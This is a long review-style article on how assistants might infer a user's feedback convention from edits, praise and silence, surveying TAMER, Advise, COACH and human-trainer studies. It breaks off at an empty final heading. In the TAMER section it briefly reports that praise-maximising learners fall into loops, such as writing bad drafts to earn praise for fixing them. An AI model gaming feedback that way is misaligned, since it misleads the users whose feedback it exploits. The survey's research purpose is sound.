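# Inferring how an individual user gives feedback from a few interactions

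## What a feedback convention is

AI assistants learn partly from the people who use them. A feedback signal is anything a user observably does in response to the assistant, such as praising, criticising, scoring or rewriting an answer, or moving on without comment. Different users can mean different things by the same signal. A user's feedback convention is the rule by which that user turns a judgement of the assistant's behaviour into a signal. An assistant that assumes the wrong convention can draw the wrong lesson from sincere feedback.

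Suppose a user asks for an email telling a client that a delivery will be late. The assistant drafts 400 words, and the user cuts the draft to 250 and sends it. The edit could be read in three ways. On the approval reading, it means the draft was poor because it was too long, and the size of the cut shows roughly how poor. On the target-action reading, it means the user wanted exactly the 250-word version. On the relative-improvement reading, it means the new version is better than the old one, but 150 words would have been better still. If the same user asks for a similar email the next day, the assistant should write 250 words on the target-action reading and fewer on the relative-improvement reading. The approval reading only gives it a reason to stay away from 400.

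The choice also matters in training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard ways to train a model on an edit: train it to copy the edited text, to prefer the edited text over the original, or to reduce the amount of editing needed. The paper tests the first two with users simulated by a language model that had a hidden list of style preferences. Thorough editors fixed everything on the list, while partial editors fixed only some of it each time. The score was how much editing a thorough user still had to do after training, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better. Neither method was best in every case. On summaries, copying did better than the preference method when the training edits came from thorough editors (0.54 against 1.08) and worse when they came from partial editors (0.93 against 0.83). On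 emails, the preference method did better with both. Some of these differences probably reflect problems in training, because the partial-editor gap on summaries is smaller than the spread between training runs, and the preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they hit the length limit.

### Signal, preference and convention

A preference is what the user wants done, such as keeping an email short. It differs from the signal, here an edit, though people often talk as if the two were the same. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a 150-word email. Ana always rewrites a draft until it is right, so she cuts it to 150 words. Ben trims a little and expects the assistant to cut further, so he cuts it to 250. They have the same preference but send different signals. Carla wants 250 words and edits the way Ana does, so her edit is identical to Ben's, but her next draft should be 100 words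 longer than his.

A user may also edit a draft to suit a personal preference and to correct it at the same time, as *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) notes, so it can be unclear whether a deleted paragraph was too wordy or false. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a system can take a lack of response as agreement, but the user may have been too busy to complain.

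The closest formal version of the distinction comes from research on recommender systems, which choose news stories or videos for people. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) write x for the user, a for the recommended item, r for the user's hidden satisfaction and y for the observable response. The convention is then the probability of each y given x and r. They assume that once x and r are fixed, y does not depend on a. People may therefore communicate differently from one another, but each person expresses satisfaction in the same way about every item.

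The algorithm was tested on simulated users. Half used "good" words for good results and "bad" words for bad ones, and the other half reversed this. The algorithm sorted both the users and the words into the correct two groups without any information about whether a result was good. This is a clean demonstration, but the case was easy because there were only two conventions and they were exact opposites.

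### Policies, values and Bayes' rule

A policy is the assistant's current way of choosing what to do in each situation. For the same request, it may produce a long draft 70% of the time and a short one 30% of the time. The value of an action is how much good the user can expect from it, including later consequences. For example, a very terse email may save time today but require two clarifying messages tomorrow. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average result of following the current policy.

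To reason about which convention a user follows, an assistant can give each hypothesis a probability and revise it as signals arrive. Bayes' rule does this in one line, with h for a hypothesis about the user and s for a signal:

P(h | s) = P(s | h) × P(h) / P(s)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis h before seeing the signal s. P(s | h) is the likelihood, the probability of s if h is true. P(h | s) is the posterior, the probability of h after seeing s. Dividing by P(s), the overall probability of s, makes the posteriors add up to one across all hypotheses.

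In the email example, all three readings predict the first cut about equally well, so it barely changes the prior. The second day's edit is more informative. Suppose the assistant drafts 250 words and the user cuts them to 180. The calculation below uses invented but plausible likelihoods.

| What the first edit meant | Prior | Likelihood of a second cut | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too long" | 1/3 | 0.20 | 25% |
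| "Send exactly this" | 1/3 | 0.05 | 6% |
| "Shorter, keep going" | 1/3 | 0.55 | 69% |

The second row still has a small likelihood because the user might want exactly 180 words for this particular client. A full hypothesis therefore has to specify both a preference and a convention, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, describe the same logic for a robot whose teacher has a plus button and a minus button. The teacher might be comparing the robot's latest action with the best possible action, the best one seen so far, or the last few actions. If the robot repeats an action in the same situation, these hypotheses predict different changes in the button presses, so the presses can show which comparison the teacher is making.

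Learning from human feedback means training a system on people's signals instead of a hand-written measure of success. In a common form, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training adjusts the assistant to score well with the reward model. Training the reward model requires a likelihood, which is an assumption about how people choose. The popular choice is the Boltzmann model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that this model gives every option a hidden utility, which the person perceives imperfectly. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a person choosing between two drafts whose utilities differ by one unit picks the better draft about 73% of the time. The model treats these mistakes as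 random, with no systematic pattern.

Simpler methods also make assumptions about people. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, argues that every algorithm that learns from a teacher relies on some interpretation of that teacher, even one that just maximises praise minus criticism. If a teacher praises more often than she criticises and stops responding once the learner has mastered the task, this algorithm scores highest by learning slowly, which is not what the teacher meant.

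### Why a new user is a special case

New users supply very few signals, so an assistant needs a good starting guess, which would matter less if it had thousands of signals from each person. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. Users rated some 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns with a thumbs up or down, fewer than one rating per person. Automated analysis found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, or roughly eight turns per developer over the whole period. The study excluded anyone with ten requests or fewer, so a real newcomer would supply fewer signals.

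Users rarely give feedback, and when they do, it is often vague. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which about 4% contained any feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong".

*COPE* (2026), a study of personalisation, builds this scarcity into its set-up. The assistant starts with no knowledge of its users, and each user comments only with some fixed probability after an exchange. However, each comment comes with a score that is defined as the user's overall satisfaction, so the assistant has to discover the user's preference but already knows the feedback convention.

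One remedy is a calibration session. Designers of brain-computer interfaces tell a user which answer to intend, record the brain signal, and repeat until the system can match signals to meanings. Grizou (2019) writes in *The Open Vault Challenge* that these sessions are often tedious. An email assistant could likewise ask a new user to grade twenty sample drafts, but few people would be willing to do that. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also warn in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking users directly for feedback can be disruptive.

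So the assistant has to guess while doing real work. If it wrongly settles on "keep going", the client gets a curt note that does not explain the delay, or the user has to put the explanation back in. It is less clear how many users leave over such mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose early messages had a more negative tone were slightly less likely to come back, but the correlation was only 0.15 and does not show that bad experiences caused them to leave.

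### The bootstrapping problem

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is an early statement of the problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. The paper notes that people are generally poor at training systems with numerical rewards, and that the rewards they give often depend on the system's current policy. It says that in the longer term algorithms should learn to adapt to how humans give feedback, but that this poses a bootstrapping problem. To learn to interpret feedback, an algorithm needs feedback on its interpretations, and it cannot yet interpret that feedback either.

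They partly addressed this by starting from well-established forms, such as demonstrations and choices between two options, and using those to learn the meaning of less familiar ones. Cederborg and Oudeyer had proposed much the same approach four years earlier. If the email user once writes "keep client emails under 200 words", the assistant can be fairly sure of that preference. It can then check which convention would have produced the user's earlier edits.

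Grizou's demonstration works without any trusted signal. A user opens a vault by entering a four-digit code, one digit at a time. In each round, the screen colours some digits yellow and the rest grey, and the user presses an unlabelled button to report the colour of their digit. For each possible digit, the machine works out what every press would have meant. A button's meaning stays the same across rounds if the digit is right but switches between yellow and grey if it is wrong, so the machine learns the code and the buttons' meanings together. The method needs a known list of possible goals and a user who presses consistently.

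Consistency is not always enough to identify a convention. When the hidden quantity is whether the user is pleased, "praise means good" and "praise means bad" can fit the data equally well if the assumed preference is also reversed. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) proves that learning can still succeed under three assumptions: the feedback carries information about the hidden reward, it depends on nothing else, and random actions usually turn out badly. The third assumption distinguishes the two readings, because the usual response to random actions must then mean the user is displeased. The second assumption is a serious limitation here, since it implies that everyone signals in the same way. Maghakian and colleagues relaxed it to allow personal conventions, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends that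 work to tasks with several steps. Maghakian and colleagues also cite a proof that no learner can succeed without some assumption linking feedback to reward.

Language models have made feedback in words much easier to interpret. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people played a game in which they described abstract shapes for a model to select. After each round of games, a language model read the players' messages and labelled each selection by whether the player sounded satisfied afterwards. It could do so even when the model making the selections was bad at the game. Training on those labels raised the success rate from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The original model, redeployed at the end, succeeded only 33% of the time, so the players' growing skill does not explain the gain.

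In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) likewise use the fact that a model often answers better once it has the user's follow-up message, and they train it towards that better answer. Both methods work because words like "great" and "not again" have public meanings that a model has already learned. Chen and colleagues apply the same decoding rule to every player, and it counts simply moving on as approval. A trimmed email or a score of seven out of ten has much less public meaning, so the bootstrapping problem probably remains for feedback of that kind.

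### Personal, contextual and adaptive models

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a single model of how people give feedback is the wrong goal. They say that most methods assume people are rational apart from some noise, and perform badly when that assumption fails. They want models that are personal, contextual and dynamic.

Models of user feedback should be personal, because personality and prior knowledge affect feedback. A conscientious user may judge the same work differently from a careless one, and a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still evaluate it well. Models should also be contextual, because feedback depends on setting and social norms. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. Finally, models should be adaptive, because the user and the system both learn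 during the interaction, and the user's energy and motivation change.

This position paper poses eighteen research questions and reports no experiment, so its case depends on evidence from other work that people differ in how they give feedback. The main counterargument, which Lindner and El-Assady accept, is that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and more realistic models will likely make it harder. This is especially difficult with a new user, because each additional way people may differ has to be estimated from the same few signals.

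Maghakian and colleagues compromise by assuming that each user has a personal convention that stays fixed across everything the user sees. The email user may not fit this assumption. They may trim every draft on Monday but accept a 400-word one on Friday because they are tired, because this client likes detail, or because a week of editing seemed to change nothing. Eight hints in nine weeks are far too few to separate those explanations, so an assistant has to base most of its assumptions about a new user on sources other than that user.

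## Three readings of the same correction

By 2017 researchers had based a learning rule on each of the three readings, mostly so that people could train robots and game characters by pressing buttons for good and bad. Each rule's mathematics shows exactly how it assumes the user gives feedback.

The email user can illustrate all three readings. Suppose this user values a long draft at 2, a medium one at 6 and a short one at 10, and finds anything worth 5 or more acceptable. Below, s is the situation (a request for an email about a late delivery), a is an action (a draft of some length) and Q(s,a) is the value of that action in that situation.

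### Approval

On the approval reading, the signal rates the draft on a fixed scale. Here the signal is the draft's value minus 5, so a long draft gets −3, a medium draft +1 and a short draft +5, regardless of the day.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a system called TAMER on this idea. A person watches the learner and sends positive or negative numbers. For each action in each situation, TAMER keeps a prediction Ĥ(s,a) of the number this person would give. After a signal h, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s,a), and moves the prediction part of the way towards h. Then it takes the action with the highest prediction:

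a = argmax Ĥ(s,a)

TAMER treats feedback as a direct label on the action, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already taken later consequences into account. It does not try to maximize praise over time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that systems which do often fall into loops that repeatedly earn praise. An email assistant of that kind might learn to write bad drafts so that it can earn praise for fixing them.

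TAMER can still get stuck on medium drafts with a user who praises everything acceptable. If all predictions start at zero, the prediction for long drafts falls below zero after the assistant tries one. If the assistant tries a medium draft next, the prediction for medium drafts rises above zero and stays the highest, so the assistant never finds out that a short draft would earn +5. Knox and Stone defend always taking the action with the highest prediction because a good trainer, they argue, criticises any undesired action until another overtakes it. But an approval user has no reason to criticise a medium draft. Knox and Stone accept that the learner needs to experiment more when the trainer is unaware of some actions or unsure of their value.

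They also suspected that the scale shifts because people raise their standards as the learner improves. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could adapt to a changing scale.

### Target action

On the target-action reading, the signal shows whether the draft was the one the user wanted. The short draft is right and the other two are wrong, even though the user would have been willing to send the medium one.

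Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), turned this reading into an algorithm called Advise. It treats each "right" or "wrong" as a label that is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

P(action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 80%, two give 94% and three give 98%. With C = 0.55, two give only 60%, and at C = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

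Griffith and colleagues also assume that the user wants a single action in each situation, so a label on one action is also evidence about the others. Suppose C is 0.8 and the three drafts start out equally likely to be the target. One "wrong" for the long draft and one for the medium draft raise the short draft's probability to 67% before the assistant has written one. This inference is very efficient if the user has one target, but misleading with an approval user, because it treats praise for the medium draft as evidence against the short one. Three "rights" for the medium draft and one for the short draft make the medium draft 16 times as likely to be the target, possibly only because the assistant wrote it more often.

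The experiments used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. Scores were scaled so that 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.54 for the usual method of turning labels into reward points. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, the points method did slightly better in Pac-Man (0.17 against 0.13) and Advise did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05). To build the teacher, Griffith and colleagues marked the optimal action in every state by hand. Where a state had several optimal actions, they changed the game's scoring so that only one remained. The results therefore show how well the rule works for a user with one target, but not how common such users are.

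### Relative improvement

On the relative-improvement reading, the signal reports the draft's advantage over what the assistant usually writes:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the assistant's drafts under its current policy. If it writes long drafts 70% of the time and short ones 30% of the time, V is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4, and a medium draft has an advantage of +1.6. That advantage is about +4 if the assistant almost always writes long drafts (V ≈ 2) and about −4 if it almost always writes short ones (V ≈ 10). If it writes only long and short drafts, the advantage becomes negative when more than half of them are short.

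MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this reading, after an experiment suggested that people judge a learner's actions against its earlier behaviour. In a standard actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH has no critic and uses the person's signal f instead:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

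Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, π(s,a) is the current probability of the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to move θ to make the action more likely. A positive signal makes the draft more likely, and a negative one less likely. Dividing by π(s,a) keeps common actions from becoming more likely merely because they come up often. If f equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

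Under this convention, praise fades as the assistant learns. A short draft gets +8 if the assistant otherwise writes only long ones, +4 when half its drafts are short, and +0.8 when 90% are. TAMER handles this badly. Suppose it predicts 8 for short drafts and 4 for medium ones, and the user now gives each short draft +0.8. If each signal moves the prediction a fifth of the way toward the signal's value, the prediction for short drafts drops below 4 after four signals. TAMER then goes back to medium drafts, even though the user praised every short one.

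MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after one mild reward for staying, it drove off. COACH does not have this problem, because any positive signal strengthens the behaviour. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. However, the trainer was a co-author who deliberately used the fading praise that suits COACH.

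The opposite mismatch seems less harmful, at least for one-off tasks like this email. COACH's convergence proof holds if the user subtracts any number from Q, as long as it is the same for every action. The advantage subtracts V, but subtracting a constant 5 also works, so approval scores of −3, +1 and +5 should still lead COACH to short drafts eventually. If the user gives only a thumbs up or down, medium and short drafts get the same signal, and COACH could settle on either. The mismatch may do more harm in tasks with many steps. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, report that in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulations, convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the algorithm's assumption.

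The relative-improvement reading also requires the user to know V(s). Users can only estimate the assistant's policy from the behavior they have seen. A new user has seen very little, and may judge the first draft against a different assistant or a human colleague.

### Where the readings agree and part

Researchers sometimes disagree on how to classify these rules. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes TAMER as learning a reward function and Advise as using labels on the policy. The same researchers' 2021 survey instead places TAMER among methods that treat feedback as a value and Advise among those that treat it as a reward. Comparing the signals each reading predicts is a more reliable way to tell the readings apart.

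| Draft | Approval | Target action | Relative improvement, assistant usually writes long | Relative improvement, assistant usually writes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (worth 2) | Criticism (−3) | Criticism | About 0 | Criticism (−8) |
| Medium (worth 6) | Praise (+1) | Criticism | Praise (+4) | Criticism (−4) |
| Short (worth 10) | Praise (+5) | Praise | Praise (+8) | About 0 |

Only the medium draft would be praised under one reading and criticized under another. While the assistant mostly writes long drafts, praise for a medium one is strong evidence against the target-action reading but fits both approval and relative improvement. Once the assistant mostly writes short drafts, criticism of a medium one counts against approval but fits the other two. The assistant needs feedback from both periods to single out relative improvement, and a new user has only given feedback in the first.

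Even then, if Knox and Stone's suspicion is right and an approval user's standard rises from 5 to 7, that user will also praise medium drafts at first and criticise them later. But the approval user would keep praising short drafts, while a relative-improvement user would gradually stop commenting on them. If the assistant went back to writing long drafts, the relative-improvement user would start praising medium ones again, but the approval user probably would not.

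### Edits and the options behind them

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat feedback of every kind as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. To interpret a signal, a designer specifies the options and a "grounding", which maps each option to something the system could do. The person chooses according to the Boltzmann model, where an option's utility is r, the value of the behaviour it maps to.

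A person who switches off a robot could have left it alone instead. Switching it off means the robot stands still from that moment, and leaving it alone means it carries on, so the robot can infer that the person thought standing still was better.

Jeon and colleagues map praise to what the robot did and criticism to what the person expected it to do. With β = 1, a user who expected a long draft and got a medium one praises it 98% of the time, and a user who expected a short one praises it 2% of the time. This is close to the relative-improvement reading, except that the draft is compared with what the user expected instead of the assistant's actual policy. Changing the comparison gives the other readings. If criticism maps to a barely acceptable draft worth 5, the medium draft earns praise 73% of the time whatever the assistant usually does, as on the approval reading. If criticism maps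 to the best possible draft, the medium draft earns praise 2% of the time, as on the target-action reading. The model is less convincing when a draft exactly matches the comparison. It then predicts praise and criticism half the time each, because silence is not an option.

The readings of an edit also assume different options. Suppose the user cuts a long draft to a medium one.

| Reading | What the user chose between | What follows | What it implies about a short draft |
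|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Changing the draft a little or a lot | The bigger the edit, the worse the original | Nothing |
| Target action | Every text the user could have written | r(edited) ≥ r(any alternative) | It is no better than the medium one |
| Relative improvement | The original and the edited text | r(edited) ≥ r(original) | It could be better or worse |

All three readings imply that something was wrong with the long draft. They differ in what they imply about the short draft, which the user never saw, and the difference can be very large. Suppose the assistant is comparing two hypotheses: the long, medium and short drafts are worth 2, 6 and 10 to this user, so short is best, or 2, 10 and 6, so medium is best. With β = 1, the target-action reading makes the edit about 55 times as likely under the second hypothesis. On the relative-improvement reading the ratio is 1.02, so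 the edit is almost no help in choosing between them. An assistant that wrongly assumes the user chose from all three drafts would therefore become almost certain, after one edit, that this user doesn't want short emails. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit option sets are risky because the system cannot observe them and may get them wrong.

Both readings appear in work on robots. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) describe some systems that store a person's correction as the right action, and another that uses it only as a direction for improvement. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) define a correction only as better than the original. But they simulate corrections with expert policies, and use the same high-quality corrections as demonstrations of optimal behaviour, so their experiments can't show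 what happens when a person stops editing halfway.

Misra and colleagues' theory of learning from edits falls between the other two readings. They assume that a user is more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, and that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a small chance of writing the best possible text. The theory therefore allows for users who fix only part of a draft, while an occasional thorough edit can still reveal the target.

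### Silence, a grudging "fine" and a half-finished edit

The learning rules handle silence differently. TAMER ignores it, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied. COACH makes no change either, but there silence means that the action was about as good as usual. In Chisari and colleagues' system, every action counts as good until the teacher corrects it or presses a button. Misra and colleagues record an untouched draft as an "empty edit" with zero cost. A model that learns by copying edited text would then learn to copy the unchanged draft, while one that learns from comparisons would have nothing to compare.

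These choices matter most when the assistant is doing badly. If it always writes long drafts, each new one has an advantage of zero, so a relative-improvement user may say nothing about drafts they dislike. A system that takes silence as approval would learn to keep writing them. The meaning of silence can also vary. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told some people training a Pac-Man player that silence would count as positive feedback, and told others that it would count as negative. People used silence to match what they had been told, and the learner had to interpret it the same way to do well.

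On the approval reading, a grudging "fine" fits a draft worth slightly more than 5, such as the medium one. On the relative-improvement reading, it suggests that the draft is about as good as usual, so "fine" would be an odd response to the first medium draft after a week of long ones. Advise has only two labels, so "fine" must count the same as either "perfect" or "no".

Jeon and colleagues' framework can help interpret the tone. They give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. Standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted that would have said so. By the same logic, a user who said "fine" when they could have said "great" was probably not delighted. This inference only works if the user ever says "great", and some people don't. The set of words a user chooses from is therefore part of their convention. The user also chose to comment rather than edit,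 which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice. This suggests that the draft wasn't worth fixing, though the user might also have been short of time.

Now suppose the user shortens the draft but leaves in the wrong delivery date. On the target-action reading, the wrong date is part of the text the user wanted, so an assistant that copies the edit learns the error. On the relative-improvement reading, the assistant learns only about length, because both versions contain the date. That is safer here, but the assistant also learns nothing from the parts the user left alone because they were good, such as the greeting. The approval reading measures the fault by the size of the edit, so it leaves out the date, which may be the more serious problem.

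### "Be concise" and the question of scope

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) is about training models to use feedback within a conversation. It gives an example that the three readings do not cover. Two leading commercial models each wrote a long explanation of a small algebra problem about the price of a pencil, and the user replied "be concise". One model rewrote its explanation in a few sentences. The other said it would keep its responses concise from then on but did not rewrite the explanation.

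Klissarov and colleagues consider the rewrite obviously right. It probably is, since the user was still waiting for a usable answer, but the promise was also a reasonable response to the message, and a good assistant would do both. The exchange shows that two models can match completely on the judgement (too long, shorter is better) and still differ on which behaviour it covers, though a single exchange can't show how often models make the mistake.

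Feedback can apply to past behaviour as well as future behaviour. COACH lets the trainer decide how much past behaviour a signal should affect. On the TurtleBot, the effect of a +1 reward fell by half for actions about half a second back, while the effect of a +4 reward fell by half only for actions nearly four minutes back. The trainer used the larger reward to reinforce a whole sequence of turning, approaching and stopping. Similarly, someone who writes "perfect" after an hour of work with an assistant may mean the last paragraph or the whole hour.

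*RLVF* (2024) found evidence that language models apply feedback too broadly. It tested existing ways of teaching a model from a spoken or written comment, using 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts, and the resulting models also followed the feedback where it was irrelevant. Its own method, which trains on prompts inside and outside the intended scope, substantially reduced this problem and made the models only slightly less likely to follow the feedback where it did apply.

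The wording of a correction can hint at how long it is meant to apply. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell the listener to take a specific action, from descriptions, which give information about what is valuable. "Cut this to 150 words" is an instruction, and "my clients stop reading after the first paragraph" is a description. In the paper's model, instructions work best when the listener will act only briefly, and descriptions work best over longer periods. A listener can therefore infer the intended period together with the preference, which reduces the risk of error from a wrong model of the speaker. "Be concise" is hard to interpret because it has the form of an instruction but would make just as much sense as a lasting rule.

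Scope could reasonably count as a fourth dimension of a convention. The three readings differ over what the user is comparing the draft with, whereas scope is about which drafts the judgement applies to. Under any of the three readings, the user could mean this email, all emails to this client, or everything the assistant writes. The main objection is that Jeon and colleagues' framework can already treat scope as a detail of the grounding, since "Be concise" could map to a shorter version of this answer or to shorter answers from now on. That works formally, but someone still has to specify the scope, and none of the three readings determines it.

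However, scope is not fully independent of the readings. The exact text of a target-action edit is rarely useful beyond one email, so that reading tends to go with a narrow scope. On the relative-improvement reading, scope can change the signal. Suppose the assistant writes long drafts to clients and short ones to colleagues, equally often, and the user values them on the same scale. The assistant then writes a client a medium-length draft, which the user values at 6. If the user compares it with the usual client emails, which average 2, its advantage is +4 and the user praises it. If the user compares it with all the assistant's emails, which average 6, its advantage is zero and the user says nothing.

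## How people differ when they give feedback

To guess a new user's feedback convention, an assistant needs to know which conventions people follow and how common each one is. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people train a simulated dog or a robot. The researchers know which actions were right, so they can see whether a person praised, criticised or did nothing after a right or wrong action. But they often report group averages, which may not describe anyone in the group.

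### When people respond and when they stay silent

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people teach a cartoon dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat came from one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

Loftin and colleagues classified each session by its training strategy, which is how the trainer tended to respond to right and wrong actions: with praise, criticism or silence. "Usually" in the table means more than half the time. The volunteers came from a university and online dog-training communities. The other group came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and trained a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow.

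| Training strategy | Right actions usually get | Wrong actions usually get | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Praise | Criticism | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Praise | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Criticism | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The trainer's strategy determines what silence means. Suppose a reward-focused trainer praises 90% of right actions and criticises only 10% of wrong ones. Silence is then nine times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. The ratio is reversed for a punishment-focused trainer with the opposite habits. Mistakes weaken the inference. The volunteers' explicit feedback was wrong about 8.5% of the time (one reported mixing up the buttons at first), which would cut the ratio from nine to about five.

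The two groups differ so much that an assistant could not safely take its prior from either. Recruitment probably explains much of the gap, since many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The pattern was weaker in the second, but only four people there had no experience. Mechanical Turk workers did not treat the learner significantly differently when it looked like a dog than when it looked like a robot. They also earned a bonus if the learner did well, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything, although tripling the bonus barely changed the mix of feedback strategies.

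These are counts of sessions. The 227 volunteer sessions came from 105 people, so someone who trained several dogs is counted several times. The figures therefore don't show what share of people had each habit.

Loftin and colleagues found that a trainer's feedback strategy usually lasts for a whole session. They split each session in half and classified the halves separately. The strategy stayed the same in 84.7% of sessions in the first study and 92% in the second. In the first study, about 44% would have matched by chance if the halves had been unrelated. However, the sessions were short, with 100 rats taking less than four minutes. The most common change, in 6.9% of sessions in the first study, was from reward-focused to balanced. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began punishing mistakes once the dog was mostly right, to protect what it had learned.

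A training strategy describes when a person responds, not what they compare the action with. Still, the split sessions allow a rough test of the relative-improvement reading. Under that reading, a trainer stays silent when the dog does what it usually does. The trainer should therefore look reward-focused in the first half of a session, when the dog is mostly wrong, and punishment-focused in the second, when it is mostly right. Only one of 227 sessions showed this pattern. This suggests that few of these trainers followed the reading strictly, but the test is weak because many dogs never learned the whole task and the interface had only one strength of praise.

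*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) describes trainers in more detail, using five numbers: how often someone responds, how quickly, how strictly, how accurately, and how far they lean towards praise or criticism. Its 22 participants watched a robot arm try to put a cup over a small ball-shaped robot and pressed one button for good actions and another for bad ones. About half left some actions unanswered, and 90% leaned slightly towards praise. Most were also lenient, praising actions that were decent but not the best available. Strictness resembles the cut-off in the approval reading.

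In simulations, a learner based on TAMER did worse as the trainer became less strict and praised second-best actions more readily. With a lenient enough trainer, it failed to learn the task. Favouring praise over criticism did little harm unless the trainer never criticised.

People had limited insight into their own habits. Huang and colleagues asked participants to adjust a simulated teacher until it gave feedback the way they had. Their settings for lean matched their behaviour fairly well (a correlation of 0.63), but their settings for strictness were uncorrelated with it (−0.01). Some habits also changed during the study. One participant described tolerating failed catches at first, so that the robot would explore, and criticising more once it had improved. This is close to feedback based on relative improvement, which a model with five fixed numbers cannot represent. Huang and colleagues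 list change within a person as a limitation.

### Judging against earlier behaviour

The most direct evidence for the relative-improvement reading comes from the experiment that led MacGlashan and colleagues to build COACH. Mechanical Turk workers trained a simulated dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog cut through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats.

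The first step of the third round was the same for everyone, but the ratings were not.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse (through the green) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| The same (detour) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Better (shortest route) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The dog's history changed the ratings of the step from negative to positive, so at least some people took that history into account instead of judging the step by a fixed standard. This is good evidence against building an assistant that only considers fixed standards.

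These are group means, and each person saw only one history, so the experiment cannot show whether any individual user judges relatively. The spread of scores suggests that some people judged relatively and others did not. Among people whose dog had improved, at least half gave +24 or more, yet the mean was only +9.8. The lower half must therefore have averaged below zero, so a good number of people criticised a clear improvement. The mean would be almost the same if 60% of the group gave +30 for the improvement and 40% gave −20 because the detour was still wrong.

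The negative ratings don't fit the strict version of this interpretation either. A detour after two earlier detours has an advantage of about zero, so people should have rated it neutrally and given the harshest ratings to dogs that had got worse. Instead the repeated detour had the lowest mean rating, although the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps many people compared the detour with the best route. Or, because the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance and couldn't respond to feedback, they may have been annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of criticism.

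### Praise as a message

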